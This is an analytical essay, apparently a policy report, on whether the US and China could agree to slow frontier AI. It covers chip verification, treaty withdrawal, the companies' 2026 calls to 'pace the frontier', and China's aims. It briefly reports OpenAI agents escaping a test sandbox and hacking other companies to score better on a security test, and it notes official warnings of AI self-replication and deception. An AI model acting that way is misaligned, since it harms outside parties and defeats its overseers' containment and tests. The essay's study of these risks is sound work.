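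Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 is a clear case of a government resisting inspections because of what else they might reveal. Saddam Hussein's government had no banned weapons left to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore failed to reassure other governments, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers limited their largest warships, which spies could count without permission. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

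Large data centres are a little like those warships. Satellite images can reveal them and, as at Horinger, give a rough idea of their capacity, but can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors who get close enough to find out may also see a company's methods, its customers' data or military work.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has this problem. An American company that showed its code and data to the technical body would have to assume that Beijing might learn what was in them, even though inspectors could not take files away. The register of data centres would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that governments could more easily disable chips gathered in known places, but a government that fears an attack will consider it a disadvantage.

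### Checking what chips are doing

Current proposals are designed to let inspectors learn whether a rule was broken and very little else. The simplest checks are made outside the chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while running a finished model takes much less traffic between them. Inspectors could therefore fit slow cables between groups of chips, so that the owner could keep serving customers but not train a large model. They could also measure electricity, heat and network traffic. None of these checks requires them to read code. The slow cables work only as long as training needs fast connections, which is why the draft would restrict research into training across scattered sites.

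In a second method, the owner declares what its chips have been doing, and inspectors repeat some of the work to see whether they get the same result. Running these checks on a sealed computer that output only "match" or "no match" could protect the owner's secrets. But each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the computer, and both employ experts in such tampering.

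Chips could eventually do the checking, by reporting how their owner uses them or by shutting down when they lose permission to run. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing versions that could withstand a capable state would take two to five years, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Until such chips exist, they propose keeping inspectors on site or switching the hardware off. At sensitive sites, such as those of intelligence agencies, they would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. This concession is reasonable, but the other side would suspect those sites most.

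Even perfect checks at declared sites would miss hidden ones. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 top-end chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect great difficulty below 100. *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. That would still leave 150,000 untraced for every ten million. If those were all as good as an H100, they would have nearly twice the computing capacity of Horinger.

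Kokotajlo argues that such a secret project could not keep pace with the open ones. His argument is persuasive while the open projects are advancing, but much less so between 2035 and 2040, when they would make no progress.

Checking how existing models are used is harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. A company might use thousands of copies of a permitted model for banned AI research, and from outside this could look like ordinary customer service. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that it was not obvious existing models could contribute much to such research. That assumption becomes less safe with each stronger model, so a verification system that would be adequate this year may not be in 2030.

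### Getting out

Governments are more willing to enter an agreement that they can leave, but they also worry that the other side will leave first. Finke proposes that the limits last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising them. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. Before then, a member could withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred.

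The notice period matches the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre so far, so a member that gave notice when an outsider started building one would be free to respond by the time the outsider finished. The period is fairly short but not unusual, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers analysed.

Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and their terms are far harsher. A departing country would have to hand over or permanently disable its larger groups of chips and its chipmaking machines, and the others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms might suit a small country that had never had many chips, but the United States would be very unlikely to give up most of the world's AI hardware to leave a treaty.

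The two proposals differ on withdrawal because they deal with outsiders differently. Scher and colleagues expect members to stop an outsider, by force if necessary, so no member needs to leave quickly. Finke assumes that members may be unable to stop the outsider and lets them compete with it instead. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. Under the general law of treaties, a member usually cannot leave a treaty without a withdrawal clause unless the others consent.

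In practice, a notice period restrains only governments that announce their plans. A government that wanted a head start would begin in secret and give notice later, if at all.

Finke points out that with a fixed end date, companies that expect the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race. But in Gan's example, a nearby end date removes the temptation to cheat, because a secret programme no longer has time to catch up.

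### What each side would have to give up

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would surrender the American technological lead. The United States would also have to give up much of its current chip policy. Under the draft, members can normally buy AI chips from one another, so the United States would be selling China chips it now withholds, although inspectors would monitor their use. It could still keep chipmaking machines out of China, because those sales need the council's approval. Plan A also includes licensed chip sales.

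China would have to stop trying to catch up in chips. The draft restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, since a country with more efficient chips could hide a data centre more easily. The rule would also bind Nvidia, but Nvidia is already ahead. China would be left depending on foreign chips that Washington could cut off if the agreement collapsed, a position its leaders have spent heavily trying to escape.

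One possible bargain is for China to give up its race for better chips in return for a guaranteed supply of American ones. That supply might be the most valuable thing the United States could offer. But Gan's results suggest that every chip sold would shorten the time Washington had to respond to a breakout, so the sales would require better inspections or a limit on the number of chips.

Taiwan needs separate treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors without signing. There is a precedent in Taiwan's arrangement with the United States, under which it allows international inspections of its nuclear facilities without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

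China would also want to know what the United States would do with its lead once a pause ended. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how Washington could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Washington could start with public promises, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern their models' behaviour. But Washington may be strongly tempted to break its promises once its advantage is overwhelming, and the president who made them may no longer be in office. Patell and Guest think it would be difficult to fully reassure China if it were certain that the United States would gain such an advantage. If China doubted this, as it probably does, a more modest effort might be enough to prevent a desperate response.

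Each government would also have to let the other question its scientists and give asylum to those who reported violations. Both would find that hard to distinguish from an effort to recruit spies.

### Steps that cost less

Neither government is likely to accept all this at once, and Scher and colleagues do not expect either to. They outline a sequence that starts with hotlines and a joint promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Later, the two governments would tell each other in confidence about their most dangerous systems and give notice of very large training runs.

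Incident alerts are a natural place to begin, and the two governments announced a channel for them in September 2026. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked a Chinese bank from an American data centre, Beijing would need to know quickly that Washington had not ordered it. Such a warning exposes few secrets and could prevent a war. However, the government with the most to report may also be the most embarrassed, and the other side has little reason to believe a denial it would expect to hear whether or not it was true.

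*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) makes the best case for sharing testing methods. It proposes that the two countries discuss how to look for dangers but keep their findings private. For example, officials could agree on how to study in a laboratory whether an AI helps people make a dangerous substance, using harmless materials as a stand-in. They would not reveal the prompts that got a model to help or the biological knowledge involved. The two sides could also compare the filters that companies place around a finished model, but anything that required access to a model's inner workings would be off limits.

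This is a sensible answer to the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because it starts where openness is least risky. The United States would also benefit directly from safer Chinese models. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which a DeepSeek model gave harmful answers 94% of the time when tested with standard tricks for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for similar American models. But method and content will sometimes be hard to separate, because a good technique for finding out whether a model can design a pathogen is also a technique for getting it to design one.

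Knight and Singer blame the failure of the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, on mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. Knight and Singer propose bringing in researchers who work outside government but are close to it, such as those at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, and using Britain's AI Security Institute as a go-between.

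Their plan would not slow AI down, and they don't want it to. Shared tests would still be useful to people who do want to slow it down, since two governments can hardly agree to stop before reaching a dangerous capability if they measure it differently.

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China test their methods for checking chip use before any limit takes effect. For a trial inspection, each country could set aside one ordinary data centre, with no military work or frontier models in it, and let the other side's engineers try to work out what the chips were doing while its own engineers tried to fool them. Both countries would learn whether the checks work without having to give up any training runs.

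## American AI companies and the position of the US government

Even a trial inspection at one ordinary data centre would need an American president who thought it worthwhile. US companies and officials have argued for years that any rule that slows American AI helps China. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies partly changed their minds and asked for a slower pace, but President Trump rejected their request.

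### The argument that rules help China

American AI companies compete mainly with each other. Amodei wrote in November that the leading ones are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that lost three months to a safety rule would therefore probably fall behind an American rival before it fell behind a Chinese one. A rule that bound every American company would keep them from losing ground to each other, but Chinese companies could still catch up. China is therefore the natural objection for executives to raise against a national rule, whether they fear Chinese AI or simply dislike regulation, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive an executive has.

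OpenAI made more use over time of the argument that regulation could help China. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In March 2025 the company told the White House that burdensome state laws on American AI companies could benefit China. Two months later Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked about beating China at the same hearing, and argues that this thinking has led politicians to sacrifice regulation at home.

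Companies and investors also spent money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposed candidates who wanted strict state AI laws. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

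Official documents went further than the companies had. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, also advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military, and later joined Trump's State Department. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied that the commission had offered no evidence that China was racing for AGI. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

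The Biden administration had thought much the same. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios column whose writers recalled that every background conversation with Biden's top officials came back to China. The paper also presents the opposing case, that the race with China began as a fiction and that the real race for AGI is mostly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier criticism of the race story. He returned to the subject in April 2026 in *When the chips are down*, written with Liu, Snell and Hashim.

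The critics are probably right about whom the companies are racing, but the companies did not invent the government's worry about China. Biden's officials expressed it in private, where they had no need to appeal to voters, and Chinese models are only months behind American ones. The companies turned this general worry into an objection to particular rules.

### A letter and two essays

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment. The agents had then hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said afterwards that the world might have to slow AI down to give society time to prepare.

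A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among the signatories. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown. OpenAI supported them in a statement that placed the need "at some point in the future", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.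 An international effort would be of limited use without China, but the signatories addressed their request to the US government and left it to decide what to ask of China.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In January he had argued that a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet.

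He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, and immediately committed Anthropic to this. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. The democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei wanted China to exercise restraint that others could verify, but he did not want to give it chips in return. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he wanted measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation in addition to the limits on chips and chipmaking machines. According to The Decoder, he had described cooperation in June mainly as an alliance of democracies that would shut autocracies out, so even coordination with Beijing was a step towards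 including China.

Amodei's numbers help to explain why he asked for both China's cooperation and a longer American lead. He hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. But if the American lead is only six to 12 months, and democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, they cannot gain two years without either China's cooperation or a longer lead. However, his means of lengthening the lead gives China a reason to refuse to cooperate.

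Three of Amodei's main rivals supported him within a day or so, but they backed different measures, and only Altman promised a specific change at his own company. Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, notes that Musk preferred that competitors test each other's models before release, and that Hassabis had proposed an industry-wide standards body.

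Amodei (2026) wrote mainly about what Congress should do in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He called for risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, except for safety work. The company had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and stopped releasing new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

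A company that released two new models a year and lost the full 90 days each time would lose about six months, the low end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead. The actual loss should be smaller, because its engineers could keep working with the previous model. Chinese companies that learn from American models would probably slow down somewhat too. The wait would still use up much of the lead if China did nothing similar.

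In November, Amodei again called for the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His plan could slow frontier AI development, but it is not the agreement that Scher and colleagues want. If Washington offered China a mutual waiting period, inspectors would still struggle to distinguish computing used for AI research from computing used to serve customers.

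### Regulatory capture and antitrust

Opponents of a slowdown accuse the companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulations to protect the businesses they are supposed to control. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a House committee in September that the large AI companies must not be allowed to do this because it would stop innovation, according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made the same charge against Amodei's November plan. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that regulation would let companies that can afford large legal teams write the rules and then shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. He also objected that Amodei's plan for controlling AI included no way to control the officials who could stop it.

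This argument has some merit. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution may appeal to some customers and investors. Big companies can also bear extra costs more easily than newcomers can. But the 60- to 90-day wait would mainly affect the leading companies, which have the most to lose from a delay. The companies' motives are also weak evidence about whether the danger is real. OpenAI's agents hacked other companies, which is better evidence than anything its executives have said.

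Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, is a more practical obstacle. On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. A few public statements seem weak evidence of an agreement, especially when the leaders supported different things. Customers could have a better case if the companies did agree to hold back their products. Amodei conceded in his September essay that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

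Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption to let companies discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Each company can legally slow down on its own, but it alone would then lose ground to its competitors. A shared slowdown on any scale probably needs help from the administration, which has rejected the idea.

### What the administration has said

Trump answered Amodei's first essay within two days. In a post on 14 September, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 26 September, after President Xi's visit to Washington, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He was also unwilling to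 share much with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News.

Three days later Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls were working, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though its text leaves open whether the steps could become law.

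None of these promises limits how fast the companies may develop AI, and Trump used the occasion to talk about winning. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, adding that there would probably be no second place. This is close to the winner-take-all assumption, under which restraint is hardest to sustain in the models of racing. It also fits poorly with the accord, because if being second is as bad as Trump suggests, a company that finds a serious fault in its best model has a strong reason to carry on anyway.

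Trump sounded more moderate in November, after his party lost the midterm elections. He told CBS that he did not "mind guardrails" and was ready to work with Democrats on them, as long as the rules did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). But he was talking about domestic rules. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). Taken at face value, that rules out a global limit of the kind Scher and colleagues propose, though perhaps not a deal with China alone.

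Bessent, who leads the economic talks with China, has been more open. On 14 May he said the two countries were discussing how to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne. In September he was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks", which he expected to cover both open-weight and closed models. He made that offer in the same week that the administration rejected calls to slow down (Curi and Caputo, 2026, in *Scoop*). All these subjects concern who can misuse AI and what might go wrong with it, so a government can discuss them without giving up any of its lead.

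In May, Bessent said there would probably be no discussion with China about AI if China were ahead. In June, he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk from AI was "China getting ahead of us", and that the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

He may be right about why China entered talks, though its foreign ministry said the reason was that the two leading AI powers should work together to improve AI governance. But his view leaves the two countries little to agree on. If Washington must keep its lead to keep China talking, it can't offer to give up any of that lead. And China, as the follower, would struggle to accept a limit that froze both countries where they are, for the reasons the simple models of the race suggest. The United States and the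 Soviet Union reached their first big agreements on strategic weapons in 1972, after Moscow had largely caught up.

### The opposition in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want the opposite of Trump's policy, announced a bill on 3 September to ban superintelligence permanently. According to WLRN, a summary of the bill defined superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate people, for example by overthrowing the US government. Casar repeated the call when Amodei published his November plan. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

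The definition would need work. AI already exceeds most people at many mental tasks, so a court might find that the first half of the definition covered existing models. If the court read it as requiring superiority at everything, it might cover no models for years. A larger objection is that an American law would not bind China. On the simplest estimates, the world would gain about six months if only the United States stopped. Supporters can answer that a delay is still worth having, and that Washington would be more credible in negotiations if it asked China to accept a rule that American companies already obeyed. The point about negotiations seems fair, but it depends on China wanting a limit for its own reasons, because a Chinese government that wanted to win would welcome the American law and continue developing AI.

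Other members of Congress hold positions in between. Representative Ro Khanna said that Amodei's September plan did not go "nearly far enough" and called for a ban on AI that improves itself, with criminal penalties for companies whose AI breaks the law, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). The Frontier Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk". A future president could use that power to carry out an agreement with China.

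The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the Frontier Act, is rewriting it to include audits of recursive self-improvement. But a bill still needs Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if all senators are present, so the Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans even if every Democrat voted for it.

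Democrats don't all agree on AI, and many are as wary of China as Republicans are. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, and Mike Johnson, the Republican he would replace, both support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The new Congress may well be more willing than the old one to regulate American companies, but no more willing to make concessions to Beijing.

### Chips as a lead and as an obstacle

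The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. People who want slower AI development often support these limits. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress defend them in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, arguing that a longer lead over China would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations. They also want the government to fund verification technology now, so that rivals who distrust each other could make an agreement later.

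Nvidia has lobbied in the other direction. In December 2025, after months of pressure from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that, according to licensing records, the Department of Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. These included 150,000 for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

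If all 880,000 chips were as good as an H100, they would have about seven times the computing capacity of VNET's large data centre in Inner Mongolia. But none had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. So the licences have helped China less than supporters hoped or critics feared. But they showed Beijing that American chip policy can change when a company lobbies hard enough, which may make it doubt the value of any promised supply.

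The government then tightened the policy again. In late October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a big Nvidia customer in Singapore, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November. On 16 November the Department of Commerce issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent computing power on restricted chips in data centres abroad. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump pressed it to do so.

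The rule came out two days before Trump joined other leaders, including Xi, in Shenzhen. It was consistent with Washington's position, since chip limits protect the lead that Bessent thinks makes talks possible. But to Beijing, a government that talks about shared risks while closing off another source of computing power may seem more interested in staying ahead than in safety.

Some members of Congress want to make the limits permanent. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. A permanent ban would be harder for companies to overturn by lobbying, but it would also prevent a president from offering the most valuable American concession without Congress. If China offered to stop at some level of AI capability in return for chips, the president would first have to ask Congress to change the law.

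Distillation has become a second dispute of this kind. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Bessent told the House committee that "distill" was a polite scientific word for "steal", and Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this, since it sells access to the models its rivals are copying.

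The distillation accusations also matter for how much room there is to slow down. If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation reduces the American lead from 13 months to 6.5, stopping it could roughly double the lead without new limits on chips. The estimate is uncertain, and companies will probably never stop distillation completely, because a determined rival can keep opening accounts under false names. Limiting distillation might still be a less damaging way to protect the lead than a chip ban, because China could still build AI with its own methods.

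A longer American lead over China would result in a slowdown only if the government were willing to use it for that, and so far Trump has cited the lead as a reason to keep going. He puts it at a year or more, which by Amodei's reasoning should leave room to slow down by about as much. A more reliable estimate of the gap might not change Trump's mind, but it would at least make the disagreement clearer. Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, have proposed an annual public comparison of Chinese and American AI, according to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*.

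### How far the companies have moved the government

The companies have probably had some influence on safeguards. Trump signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's first essay, and it included outside evaluators, though not the permanent, employee-like access that Amodei wanted. Amodei said the accord called for similar steps. But OpenAI's escaped agents had also alarmed the public and Congress, and the accord required almost nothing of the administration, since it consisted of the companies' promises about their own conduct.

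The companies have made no progress with the administration on the pace of AI development. The administration rejected the idea in September, and neither Trump nor Bessent accepted it in their November remarks. Trump's more favourable comments about guardrails are more likely a response to the election than to the essays. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, and Trump spoke of working with the Democrats who had just won.

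Huang achieved more than the advocates of caution, at least for a while. He wanted to sell a product, which suited a president who likes trade deals, whereas Amodei wanted the government to restrain an industry that the president is proud of. Companies seem to influence this administration most easily when they ask for permission to do something. Persuading it to stop them is much harder, particularly when many of them have argued for years that stopping would help China.

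Even if Amodei got everything he wants, the United States would not be close to an agreement with China. Congress would limit the speed of AI development, the evaluators would start work inside the AI companies, and the United States would hold talks with China while withholding its chips. These measures might make American AI safer, and they would give American officials useful practice in checking what AI companies do. The US government would still have to decide what it was willing to give China in return for accepting a limit too.

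## Chinese AI companies and the position of the Chinese government

What the United States would have to offer China to accept a limit on AI depends on what China's leaders want from the technology. If they are trying to build superintelligence first, even a generous supply of American chips probably wouldn't persuade them to accept a limit. If they mainly want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, they would lose much less by giving up superintelligence, though they could still object to the terms.

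### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Alibaba has announced the boldest aim, superintelligence. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that human-level AI was certain to come and would be only a starting point. He described three stages in which AI would learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. But at the rate Goldman Sachs projects for 2026, the big American technology companies would together spend $53 billion in less than four weeks.

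Other Chinese companies have similar aims. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that he was working towards AGI and that a lack of chips held him back more than a lack of money. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". It also suggests that Chinese companies have come to believe in human-level AI but not yet in anything far beyond it. Wu is an exception, but he also sells cloud computing, and customers who expect superintelligence will probably buy more of it.

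The state has spent heavily on chips. In 2024 the central government and state banks set up a third national semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan, and some local governments have since cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI had become a new arena for rivalry between great powers, according to EFE's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026). The support for chips fits a race to superintelligence, but it fits other aims just as well, because cars, phones and weapons also need chips and any government under American export controls would want its own supply.

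The Chinese government's main AI plan, "AI Plus", focuses on putting AI to use. Published in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, it calls for adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar products to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for AI to be used throughout the economy and society by 2035. It has no target for superintelligence. The Communist Party's top leaders called for attention to AGI in April 2023, but they gave no target date, and the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI.

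Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They note that they are judging by China's public behaviour, which would not reveal a secret programme. But China has about 10% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, divided among many companies. A secret programme big enough to reach the frontier would have to take a large part of that compute from companies already short of it, and people would probably notice.

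A few kinds of evidence would help to tell a state race from a policy of spreading AI.

| What to look at | A state racing to superintelligence | A state spreading AI through the economy | China so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | Pools them in one or two projects | Leaves them with many companies | Many companies |
| Foreign chips | Buys all it can get | Favours its own, even at some cost in speed | Favours its own |
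| Best models | Keeps them secret | Lets companies publish or sell them | Companies publish most of them |
| Researchers | Restricts travel and directs their work | Lets them move and compete | Some reported travel limits |

China's treatment of Nvidia is probably the best clue to its government's position. In 2025 Chinese regulators told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and in 2026 Chinese buyers ordered few H200s, a better Nvidia chip that Washington had licensed. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would take every foreign chip it could get and worry about self-sufficiency later. China's leaders accepted slower progress in return for a supply that Washington can't cut off. That makes sense if they expect to compete for decades, but it would also make sense if they were planning a long race to superintelligence.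 It is therefore evidence that they aren't rushing to build superintelligence, but weaker evidence about their final goal.

On balance, several Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI, at least one wants to go beyond it, and the state mainly wants a strong AI industry that doesn't depend on the United States. The government's priorities would not reassure an American official who fears being overtaken, because a company can build a dangerous model without government orders.

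A government that isn't seeking superintelligence would give up little by accepting a ban on it, but inspectors can only enforce a limit on something they can measure. The ceiling on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose would rule out some that Chinese companies already carry out. China could therefore sincerely favour a ban on superintelligence and still refuse any version that inspectors could enforce.

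### Private companies that the state can stop

Most of China's leading AI companies are private and compete hard with one another, but the state can stop any of them quickly. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. An American president who wanted to pause OpenAI would face lawsuits and probably need Congress to act. China's leaders would face neither obstacle, so they could carry out an agreement at home more easily, but foreigners would find it harder to check whether they had done so.

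China has had rules for generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must usually pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, and its model must uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2025 national standard, companies are to test each model on at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on forbidden subjects and no more than 5% of those on acceptable subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that regulators have added rules for AI that imitates human personalities and for OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

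These rules mostly concern the content that models produce for the public. They do not apply to a model that a company builds and uses internally without offering it to people in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore train a model far beyond today's frontier without having to register it under these rules.

Regulators have written about loss of control in documents with less legal force. In September 2024 the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which the Cyberspace Administration of China oversaw, said it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The third version, released on 14 September 2026, noted that AI was becoming better at acting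 for people and at deceiving them, as reported in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). The frameworks are guidance, so a company that ignores them breaks no law.

The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are more specific, saying that developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and should leave final decisions to users. Developers may hire outside assessors, according to the Straits Times. Unlike Amodei, China has not proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies.

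### Why Chinese companies give models away

Chinese companies release open-weight models partly because they are behind and short of chips. In *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026), the Chinese commentator Zhou Li describes the approach as low prices combined with open weights. Moonshot has published the full weights of Kimi K3, DeepSeek those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Zhipu those of GLM-5.3. These models cost a fraction of the price of comparable closed American models, in some cases less than a tenth.

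A company without enough chips to serve customers worldwide can release its model for them to run on their own chips. Foreign customers who would not send their data to China may be willing to use a Chinese model in their own data centres. Free models also limit what the leading American companies can charge, which leaves them less money for the next model. A Chinese company that catches up may lose interest in giving its models away, since they would then be valuable enough to sell. Alibaba has already kept some of its best models closed.

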